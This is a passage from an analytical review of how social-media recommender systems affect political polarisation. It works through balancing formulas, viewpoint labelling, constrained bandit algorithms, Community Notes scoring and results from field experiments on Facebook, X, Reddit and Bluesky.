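where the weights apply to engagement (w_E), polarisation (w_P), departure from the baseline (w_D) and the strength of recommendations (w_R). For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is p = w_E · z / (2w_R), which brings the cost to

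z² · (w_P + w_D − w_E² / (4w_R))

If the part in brackets is negative, more extreme opinions lower the cost. With the other three weights at 1, this happens once the engagement weight exceeds about 2.8. Mariano and Frasca show that when engagement has too much weight, opinions can grow without limit, disagreement can increase, or there may be no optimal recommendation, even though the formula still includes the polarisation penalty.

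Defenders can reply that every ranking already influences people, so a platform can only choose between effects it has examined and effects it hasn't. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about preferences. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) offers some support from simulations with 100 users played by language models. All four ordinary recommendation methods increased polarisation by 0.05 to 0.12, from 0.64 in a network where users interacted only with their neighbours. The differences shrank when the researchers compared the networks after equal numbers of exposures to content, so some of the increase probably came from users seeing more content.

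This reply shows that a platform can't avoid influencing its users, but it doesn't justify steering them on purpose. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that planned ahead to maximise long-term engagement shifted users' preferences much further than the one that maximised immediate engagement, although neither was designed to change them. A recommender designed to change preferences could shift them further still.

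Limits offer a better defence. A platform can use its predictions to reject changes that would increase polarisation beyond a baseline, without trying to move anyone towards the centre. It then needs a safety margin, because a learned model can underestimate harm. It could also control what people see instead of what they think. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple feedback rule for meeting an exposure target over a period:

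adjusted score = relevance + k · max(0, target so far − exposure so far)

Suppose the target is 100 views of posts from one group of sources by the end of the week, so the target at the halfway point is 50. If those posts have had only 30 views by then and k = 0.01, each of them gets a boost of 0.01 × (50 − 30) = 0.2. The platform can count views exactly and doesn't need to estimate any user's opinion. It still has to decide which groups should have a target, and meeting the target doesn't guarantee that polarisation will fall.

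Restricting the information a recommender uses would also make abuse harder. The best recommendation for one user may depend on the opinions of everyone in the network. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) designed recommenders that use the opinions of only a chosen set of users, with some loss of performance. They aimed to cope with limited information, but such a restriction could also help protect privacy.

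Mariano and Frasca describe the weights in their objective as the platform's normative choices. Publishing the weights and the baseline would help outsiders challenge those choices, but they would also need the measured effects, preferably from an independent audit, because the weights alone can be misleading. In the earlier example with two users, a polarisation weight of 1 sounds as if it gives polarisation and clicks equal importance, yet the recommender would still choose more extreme articles.

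Users could also have the right to switch the system off. This would respect their objections but wouldn't fully protect them, because they would still hear from friends whose feeds the system controls. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who change how they click to keep their opinions from drifting too far. In that model, stronger influence from neighbours reduces the direct effect of each click but makes the effects of past clicks last longer. Such users would also make it harder to infer opinions from clicks, since their caution could look like disagreement.

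## Balancing viewpoints among the recommended items

An exposure target sets how many times users should view items from a group of sources over a period, but it doesn't control the mix in any one user's list. A platform can also compose each list so that no viewpoint crowds out the others. To do this, the recommender needs data on which viewpoint each item expresses.

### Labelling the items

Labelling articles by source takes the least work, because someone rates each outlet once and all of its articles get the same label. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used outside experts' ratings to choose 95 credible and politically varied news sources for a field experiment. Source labels are wrong when an article departs from its outlet's usual line. For example, a socialist's guest column in a conservative newspaper is labelled conservative. Non-political articles,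 such as football results, also get the outlet's label.

A text classifier judges each article separately, but it can mistake an article's subject for its opinion. Vrijenhoek (2024) used a simpler proxy for viewpoint, counting the politicians and parties mentioned in each article. The software finds the names in the text and identifies them using the Wikidata database. An article attacking a party therefore counts towards that party's share as much as one praising it.

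Language models can apply subtler labels, such as whether a post defies a political stereotype. But such a label depends on the model's representation of the stereotype, which may be outdated or wrong for a particular region.

Audience labels classify an item by the average political leaning of the people who share it. They work in any language, but a new article has no audience yet, and opponents may share an article only to mock it. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) replaces left and right labels with media frames, meaning the aspect of an issue that an article emphasises, such as its cost or its morality. This suits issues that don't divide along party lines, though two articles with the same frame can reach opposite conclusions.

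Even a fairly accurate classifier of political leaning can fail to balance a list when the recommender also selects for relevance. Suppose a pool contains 80 right-leaning articles and 20 left-leaning ones, and the classifier mislabels one in ten of each. It labels 26 articles as left-leaning, but eight (31%) lean right. Right-leaning readers will probably prefer those eight, so a recommender that fills the left-leaning places with the most relevant candidates will tend to choose them first. The list will look balanced even if the reader sees hardly any left-leaning articles.

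### Composing a list of ten

Suppose the labels are correct, the user leans right, and the recommender has predicted the relevance of 14 candidates:

right-leaning: 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58
left-leaning: 0.68, 0.64, 0.56, 0.50, 0.42

Of the ten most relevant items, eight lean right and two lean left, and their total relevance is 7.40. If the platform caps right-leaning items at six, the recommender drops the two least relevant of them (0.66 and 0.62) and adds the next two left-leaning items (0.56 and 0.50). Total relevance falls to 7.18, a loss of 3%. With a cap of five, the recommender would also replace a right-leaning item (0.70) with a left-leaning one (0.42), which brings the loss to 6.8%. Each swap loses more relevance than the one before, because the next item to remove is more relevant and the next item to add is less relevant.

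Reranking with a diversity term has no fixed cap. The recommender fills the list one place at a time, choosing the item with the highest

adjusted score = relevance + λ · average distance from the items already chosen

In this example, the distance is 1 between items with different viewpoints and 0 between items with the same viewpoint. If λ = 0.25, the right-leaning item that scores 0.90 comes first. The best left-leaning item comes second because it scores 0.68 + 0.25 = 0.93, while the next right-leaning item scores 0.86. The final list has three left-leaning items, in positions 2, 6 and 9, and a total relevance of 7.34.

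The diversity term can't guarantee any variety. With λ = 0.25, a left-leaning item can never rank above a right-leaning one whose relevance is more than 0.25 higher. Users with the most one-sided tastes therefore get the least variety. A cap applies to everyone, but it reduces relevance most for those users.

A diversity term can also have the wrong sign. Bojic, in *A Novel Model for Diversifying AI-Based Recommender Systems for Societal Well-Being*, scores political leaning with

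P = 1 − |p_u − p_c|

where p_u and p_c are the leanings of the user and the item, from 0 to 1. The paper describes this as giving higher scores to differing views, but it does the opposite. For a user at 0.2, an item at 0.2 scores 1 and an item at 0.9 scores only 0.3. Bojic reports a doubling of diversity compared with ordinary collaborative filtering on a film dataset, but this political term can't be the reason.

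### Learning what a user likes under limits

The example assumed that each item's relevance was already known. The recommender has to estimate the relevance of new articles by showing them to users. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Each choice produces a reward, such as a click, and information that helps guide the next choice. An ordinary bandit algorithm gradually settles on the items that get the most clicks, which can fill the feed with one viewpoint.

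Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, let the user limit the share of each viewpoint while the algorithm continues to learn. An earlier version, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018), gives the details. If pₐ is the probability of showing article a, every group of articles Gᵢ must satisfy

ℓᵢ ≤ Σ pₐ over the articles in Gᵢ ≤ uᵢ

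where ℓᵢ and uᵢ are the group's minimum and maximum shares. The faster of their two algorithms works as follows:

1. Keep a running average of the reward from each article.
2. Find the permitted mixture with the highest expected reward. If the groups don't overlap, first give each group's minimum share to its best article, then give the rest to the best articles that the limits allow.
3. With probability 1 − ε, draw an article from that mixture. Otherwise, draw from a fixed mixture that also respects the limits and gives every article a chance.
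4. Record the reward, reduce ε and repeat.

Celis and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall in reward, compared with always using the best permitted mixture, grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. In a simulation with two groups of articles, guaranteeing each group a minimum share of ℓ reduced the average reward by about ℓ/10. At ℓ = 0.25, that is about 3% of the best article's reward of 0.82. The loss was small because, in this simulation, the best article in the less popular group earned only 0.1 less than the overall best.

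A second simulation used data from 21 people's news reading and assumed that readers got nothing from categories they never read. The algorithms could still learn under moderate limits, but under the tightest limits they did little better than choosing articles at random within those limits.

The limits apply to probabilities, not to finished lists. Celis and colleagues say that a 75% cap on Republican-leaning articles, for example, ensures that at least 25% of the articles lean Democratic, but this is true only on average. If the algorithm draws ten articles independently, about one list in 18 will contain no Democratic-leaning articles. If the platform also labels some articles neutral, those could fill the other 25%, so it would also need a minimum for Democratic-leaning articles.

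*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) presents a prototype news search engine that shows a balanced feed next to an ordinary one. Letting users set the limits on personalisation partly answers the objection that such systems manipulate people, although users with the narrowest feeds may be the least likely to change the limits.

A control that lets users adjust their exposure to opposing views may also work unevenly across its range. *PaRIS* (Badami and Nasraoui, 2021) tested such a control, with settings from 0 to 1, in a simulation of 50 users and 200 items. When all users set it to 0.2 or 0.5, they got no opposing items. At 1, opposing items made up 32% of recommendations, but the error in predicting users' ratings was more than 14 times that of an ordinary recommender.

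### Distance from a target mixture

A platform may want to compare its lists with a target mixture instead of setting limits. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, designed a set of measures for this. If Q is the mixture of viewpoints in the list and P is the target, then

distance = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) is the entropy of a mixture, which is highest when all viewpoints have equal shares. The distance is 0 if the list matches the target and 1 if the two have no viewpoint in common.

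RADio also gives less weight to items further down the list because fewer people reach them. An item in position R has weight 1/R. The table uses these weights for the ten-item lists, with a target of half left-leaning and half right-leaning items.

| List | Positions of left-leaning items | Total relevance | Weighted share of left-leaning items | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 7, 9 | 7.40 | 9% | 0.40 |
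| Cap of six right-leaning items | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7.18 | 16% | 0.31 |
| Same cap, left-leaning items moved up | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 7.18 | 36% | 0.12 |
| Diversity term, λ = 0.25 | 2, 6, 9 | 7.34 | 27% | 0.21 |

The cap doubles the number of left-leaning items, but they all end up at the bottom, where the user may never see them. The diversity term adds only one left-leaning item and comes closer to the target. Moving the left-leaning items up doesn't change total relevance, because a simple sum ignores order, but it moves some of the user's favourite items down.

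Vrijenhoek applied the measures to data from Microsoft's MSN News. When the target was the mix of political actors in the available articles, four neural recommenders had distances of 0.12 to 0.14 from it, and random selection had 0.26. Random selection should match the available articles on average, but short lists vary a lot. If a platform draws ten articles at random from an evenly split pool, about three lists in four won't be evenly split. A platform should therefore compare its distances with those of random lists of the same length.

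Most of these measures are calculated from one user's list at a time, but fragmentation compares the news stories shown to different users. Two users can each have a balanced list and still have no stories in common to discuss. Fragmentation was 0.88 or higher for every recommender in the test, so different users saw mostly different stories.

### Approval from both camps

A list of five furious left-wing posts and five furious right-wing posts is balanced but unlikely to make anyone think better of the other side. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can disagree, deliberate or cooperate productively. They doubt that "exposure diversity", which means simply showing people sources they don't normally see, is a valid measure of bridging.

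They consider diverse approval more promising, which means favouring items liked by people who usually disagree. Suppose 60% of left-wing users and 5% of right-wing users like one post, and 30% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 32.5% against 30%. A recommender that ranks posts by their approval in the group that likes them less chooses the second, 30% against 5%. Users can approve of a post without agreeing with it, for instance because it makes a fair case for a view they reject.

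The best-known use of diverse approval is Community Notes, which began on Twitter as Birdwatch in 2021. Contributors write notes to add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. An early version required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough camp could approve its own notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced that rule with matrix factorisation, a method that recommenders commonly use to predict what people will like. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

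rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The last term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain.

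The Community Notes algorithm infers users' viewpoints from the ratings alone, adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit. An ordinary recommender would then rank notes for each user by the whole prediction, including how well the note's viewpoint matches the user's. Community Notes uses only the note's intercept, iₙ, so each note has the same score for everyone.

Suppose users in camp A have f = 1, those in camp B have f = −1, μ is 0.5 and everyone is equally generous. Eighteen users from A rate a note as helpful and two from B rate it as unhelpful. Its 90% approval is enough to pass the old rule. The model fits these ratings exactly with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0, so it attributes all of the approval to viewpoint. Ten users from each camp rate a second note, and eight in each camp find it helpful. This note fails the old rule with 80% approval, but its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.3, so it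 now ranks higher.

If only camp A had rated the first note, we couldn't tell from the ratings whether the note was helpful or merely partisan. The algorithm therefore penalises large values of iₙ more heavily than large values of fₙ. If the penalty is five times as heavy, the model splits the 0.5 of unexplained approval into 0.42 for viewpoint (fₙ) and 0.08 for helpfulness (iₙ). A note therefore needs approval from the other camp to score well.

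Wojcik and colleagues report that people with different political affiliations found the selected notes helpful, and that people who saw them were less likely to reshare the annotated posts. Meta's *Community Notes* follows the same principle, publishing a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree it is helpful. Reaching this agreement takes time, and analysts who submitted a comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes on X appeared too slowly. They say such criticism led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

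Ranking a feed this way is harder because most users never rate the posts they see, and a missing like doesn't mean disapproval. A post may also be out of date before both sides have reacted to it. Stray and colleagues avoided the wait by asking a language model whether average Democrats and average Republicans would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. But the model's answers may not match what those people value.

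Ovadya and Thorburn warn that ranking by diverse approval could fill feeds with cat videos, which people of all political views like but which do nothing for political understanding. Left-wing and right-wing users may also share a prejudice against a minority, and a post expressing it would then score well. Organised groups could use fake accounts to imitate support from the other camp. The aims of reducing polarisation can also conflict, as one intervention that Ovadya and Thorburn cite reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

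### Trusted people with unexpected views

The speaker's identity can matter as much as the message. A gun owner may ignore a campaigner's case for background checks but listen to a well-known hunter who makes the same case. Ovadya and Thorburn use the term "surprising validation" for approval from people who would normally disagree, and suggest that it can make observers reconsider their own position.

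One of the recommenders that Stray and colleagues tested on live feeds was based on this idea. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find posts in which liberal people or organisations aligned with stereotypically conservative views, or the reverse. Unlike with diverse approval, a post can qualify before anyone has reacted to it, and may qualify even if it annoys both sides.

If readers see the speaker as a traitor, the endorsement may make them trust the speaker less without making the idea more persuasive. Such posts are also unusual for their side. A feed of them can correct a false belief that everyone on the other side thinks alike, but it could lead readers to overestimate how many people there agree with them.

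### When opposing views backfire

Some designers are cautious about recommending opposing views because of an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017, they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans in the US who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. It retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn more by answering questions about the messages.

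Republicans in the treatment group became more conservative, by at least 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions. This figure covers everyone who received the offer, whether or not they read the messages. For Republicans who fully complied, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

The economist Ro'ee Levy ran a larger experiment on Facebook, and *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024) describes its design. In early 2018, 37,494 people completed an initial survey. Levy then randomly offered them subscriptions to four liberal outlets, four conservative outlets or none. In each of the two groups offered subscriptions, 53% subscribed to at least one outlet. About two months later, 17,635 participants from across the experiment answered a follow-up survey. Levy's 2021 paper reports that news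 from the other side made people less negative towards the opposing party without changing their political opinions. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them.

Other evidence also counts against a general backfire effect. The laboratory experiments by Takács and colleagues gave little support to repulsion. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in several countries in which fact-checks reduced belief in misleading claims. Stray and colleagues note that, in a trial with Meta, showing people less content from like-minded sources had no effect on polarisation.

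The two experiments are compatible because they differed in what people saw and how they came to see it. Bail and colleagues paid people to follow a stream of messages that included prominent partisans, while Levy let people choose among news outlets. Neither experiment tested these differences separately, so we can't tell which mattered.

The results still suggest filling the two extra left-leaning places in the ten-item list with news reports and posts that some right-leaning users have already approved of, which are probably safer than attacks by politicians. Letting users choose which opposing sources to follow also seems safer than adding a daily stream of partisan messages. Levy found a change in feelings but not in opinions, which is another reason for the platform to measure the two separately.

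### Who decides what counts as balance

Vrijenhoek and colleagues draw on media scholar Natali Helberger's four models of democracy, which differ in how they balance viewpoints. The liberal model sets no target for viewpoints, because it holds that news should serve each reader's own interests. The participatory model gives more space to more common viewpoints, the deliberative model gives all viewpoints equal space, and the critical model favours viewpoints that people seldom hear.

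Suppose three parties account for 60%, 30% and 10% of political coverage. A list of ten recommendations proportional to coverage has six items about the first party, three about the second and one about the third. An equal list has three or four about each. A list inversely proportional to coverage has one, two and seven. Vrijenhoek concludes that no single standard fits every news organisation, so each must choose one that suits its aims.

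Even a proportional target is ambiguous, because viewpoints could be shown in proportion to votes, survey answers or the available articles. RADio's measure of representation compares recommendations with the available articles, so a recommender can score a perfect 0 by reproducing a biased selection. *D-RDW* (2025), which describes a news recommender that steers the mix of parties and emotional tone, treats a large distance from the available articles as success because those articles don't mention parties equally. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) likewise stresses that a high or low RADio score is neither good nor bad in itself.

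The number of camps also matters, because a rule designed for two camps can miss a third group. If two large camps each contain 48% of users and a minority contains the other 4%, posts can win approval from both camps while offending everyone in the minority. Polis, an online consultation tool that Ovadya and Thorburn describe, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote and checks agreement across those groups. Using more groups can reveal smaller divides, but a group of 20 people gives only a rough estimate of what its members approve of.

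Equal treatment is least suitable for questions of fact. If a list balances five articles reporting that a vaccine is safe with five claiming, against the evidence, that it causes a disease, the list misrepresents the science. Whether employers should require vaccination is a different question, because people who accept the same evidence can still disagree. A recommender that labels articles only as "for" or "against" vaccination can't distinguish between these questions.

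Approval from both camps doesn't fully solve this problem, since both can believe the same falsehood. Wojcik and colleagues therefore used separate survey experiments to test whether notes improved people's understanding. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters more than mutual understanding.

A platform could instead remove or demote false claims first and then balance the remaining viewpoints. Stray and colleagues similarly chose a politically varied set of credible outlets. But this gives whoever judges credibility a lot of power, because excluding an outlet removes its viewpoint before any balancing takes place. Publishing the list of excluded outlets and the reasons for excluding them would let people on each side challenge those decisions.

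## Field experiments on real feeds

A list of recommendations can meet its target for balance without changing how anyone feels about the other side. To find out whether feelings change, researchers have to alter what people see on platforms they already use, then ask them how they feel. Outsiders rarely control a platform's ranking, but they can use a browser extension to change what participants see. The extension intercepts posts before a website displays them, sends them to the researchers' server and shows what the server returns. It works only in a desktop browser, so participants' phone apps keep the platform's usual ranking.

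### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues used such an extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a trial on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. They chose three ranking methods through a competition and added two based on text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent up to 50 posts to the server, and the ranker had half a second to process them. The server also received the control group's posts but returned them unchanged, so every group had the same delay.

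The five rankers were:

- Uprank Bridging, which sorted posts and comments by their average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (Downrank Toxic for short), which also subtracted points for hostile or manipulative language.
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that defied political stereotypes.
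- Diverse Approval, which replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- Add News, which inserted posts from 95 credible news outlets on topics similar to those already in the user's feed. It drew a quarter of them from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, and they made up at most 15% of a user's daily posts.

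Downrank Toxic used the formula

score = bridging − ½ · persuasion − ½ · toxicity

The bridging score is the average that the first ranker used. Persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, while toxicity covers insults, threats and similar attacks. Suppose one post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, and another scores 0.5 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging puts the first post on top. Downrank Toxic gives the first post 0.3 and the second 0.5, so it puts the second on top. Both rankers moved the average post by about 15 places in a list of 50.

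More than 250,000 people started the screening questionnaire, and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Everyone had said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop computer.

The study lasted six months, but participants had used the changed feeds for less time than that when they last reported their feelings. The two Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September 2024. Software problems delayed the other three until early October on X and Reddit, and until 21 October on Facebook. The last survey was in mid-January, three to four months after most of these dates.

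Many participants also stopped answering. The researchers received 5,700 responses just before the election and 3,739 in January, although their plan had allowed for up to about 12,000. Only 53% of the final sample of 9,386 people answered either later survey. The analysis compares each person's answers before and after the change, so the results on feelings come from about 5,000 people. Response rates were almost the same in the treated and control groups, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between them.

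### A small fall in affective polarisation

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The index of affective polarisation combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term US trend, in which the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, the fall would reverse two and a half years of growth.

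The evidence for this fall is modest. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall in the index is between about 0.003 and 0.051 standard deviations. The 1.5-degree change alone is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers tested about ten main outcomes and report no correction for multiple tests, which makes it more likely that at least one result was significant by chance. Roughly half of the change appears to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other, though neither part was significant separately.

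The table gives the results for each ranker. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
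| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Only Downrank Toxic and Add News individually had significant effects on polarisation. The trial was too small to distinguish between the rankers' effects, so this doesn't show that these two work better than the others. The result suggests that penalising hostility may matter more than promoting kindness, but the two Jigsaw rankers did not differ significantly from each other.

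The last row's figures for time probably don't describe all five rankers. They are almost identical to the combined figures for the two Jigsaw rankers, while a simple average of the five rows gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. A likely cause is that the analysis compares people who share both an enrolment date and a treatment start date. Most control users had a start date in September, which would leave few people to compare with those whose rankers started in October. The figures for individual rankers don't have this problem.

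The user experience index was based on whether people said they had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and bad news can be unpleasant even from a reliable source.

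The trial found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Add News was designed to increase knowledge of current events, but participants were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Short surveys inside the feeds also showed no significant effects. The researchers report that general trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100. On the published scale, 0 means that most people can be trusted and 100 means that you can't be too careful, so the result is a rise in trust only if they reversed the answers.

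The benefit may also have come mainly from X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the trial, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The rankers may have done little on Facebook and Reddit, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

### Hostile posts and like-minded sources

Another experiment on X changed only the amount of hostile content in participants' feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of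 these counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw in their normal feeds.

The 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days before the researchers changed some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that the treated group saw 91% fewer than the control group. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics. The treated group saw 23% more hostile posts than the control group, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees.

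Each result is only just significant at the 5% level, but together they are more convincing because the effects are in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to this result, but it is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party. If half of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, the comparable figure would be less than 1 degree. A weaker effect would not be surprising, because many people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge still saw unaltered feeds on their phones. Piccardi's participants had agreed to use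 X only in a browser, and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained little politics.

Changing whose posts people see has had less effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 users, run with Meta during the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook showed the treated users fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their political leaning. These sources supplied 54% of the posts seen by the control group and 36% of those seen by the treated group. The share from sources with the opposite leaning rose only from 21% to 28%, and most of the replacement posts came from sources without a clear leaning. None of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed detectably.

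A lack of statistical power is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers could confidently rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, but they calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of 0.019. An effect of 0.027, the size found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, would therefore probably have shown up.

The content of the posts is a better explanation. Most posts from like-minded friends are not about politics, and political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw. The Meta experiment removed about 50 like-minded posts from each person's daily feed but reduced views of uncivil posts by only 1.2 a day. Participants in Piccardi's experiment viewed 158 posts a day on average, so cutting hostile posts by 91% would have removed about 15 a day. This gap is large enough to matter even though the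 two teams defined hostility differently.

Nyhan and colleagues also suggest that adding polarising content may do more harm than removing it does good. The results on X are consistent with this, because a 23% increase in hostile posts changed feelings about as much as a 91% cut did. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In their experiments on an imitation of YouTube, Liu and colleagues likewise varied the political side of the videos but not their tone. In the slanted mixture, three of the four recommended videos came from the side just watched, instead of two. This shifted opinions detectably in only one study, on the minimum wage, where some groups moved by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the first video at random for moderates, and it affected their opinions more than the slant did, so a single session could change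 opinions even though changing one recommendation in four generally did not.

### Which outcome the researchers measured

People's political opinions can change without a detectable change in affective polarisation. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, some had to switch from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, and others had to switch the other way. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty.

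Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index covering policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If that pattern is real, the two parties' average opinions moved further apart even though their supporters disliked each other no more than before, and a platform that tracked only feeling thermometers would have missed the change.

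Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Lasting changes in whom people follow may partly explain this. If people who had switched to the algorithmic feed had then returned to a chronological one, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. However, people who used the chronological feed before the experiment had chosen it, and may respond differently from those who had stayed with the default.

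Because of this asymmetry, a null result from a trial that only removes an algorithm doesn't show that the ranking had no effect in the past. People who have used a ranked feed for years have already chosen which accounts to follow under its influence.

Field experiments can also measure perceptions. William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky, an open network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and *Nature* published the results in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by expected engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

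The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. People using the feed that limited extreme users saw less toxic content than those using the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more.

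The university's two accounts disagree about how the third feed worked. Northwestern University describes it as also lowering the chance of showing toxic posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, describes it as limiting only the loudest accounts, without judging content. A fall in toxicity would be expected if the feed filtered toxic posts directly, but if it didn't, the result suggests that a platform can reduce hostility without classifying the content of posts.

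The accounts also disagree about how the engagement feed distorted people's sense of what others found acceptable. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was, but Brady's words in the other account imply that they thought it was more tolerant. The experiment is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see and how hostile they think others are. Neither account reports whether participants' own feelings towards the other party changed, so the experiment can't be added to the evidence on affective polarisation. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to a more evenly divided platform.

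A week of changes to feeds on X shifted people's feelings, while three months of changes on Facebook did not, so the timing of the survey may matter more than the length of the trial. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people both within their feeds and after the experiment. When people saw fewer hostile posts, the in-feed surveys showed slightly more warming than the later survey, at 3.2 degrees. They also showed less anger and sadness, but those effects had disappeared by the later survey.

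None of the trials that shifted affective polarisation shows how long the shift lasts after a feed returns to normal. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray argues that this matters less for a ranking algorithm than for a one-off exercise, such as watching a film about the other party. One-off exercises narrow the thermometer gap by about 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off, while a platform can keep using a new ranking. The post overstates this by calling the effects permanent and potentially compounding, because participants might get used to a new feed after a year or find the removed content elsewhere.

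### Friends whose feeds stay the same

These trials all assigned individuals to feeds, and most of each participant's contacts were not taking part. The trials therefore measured the direct effect of a new feed but not interference, the effect that passes between users.

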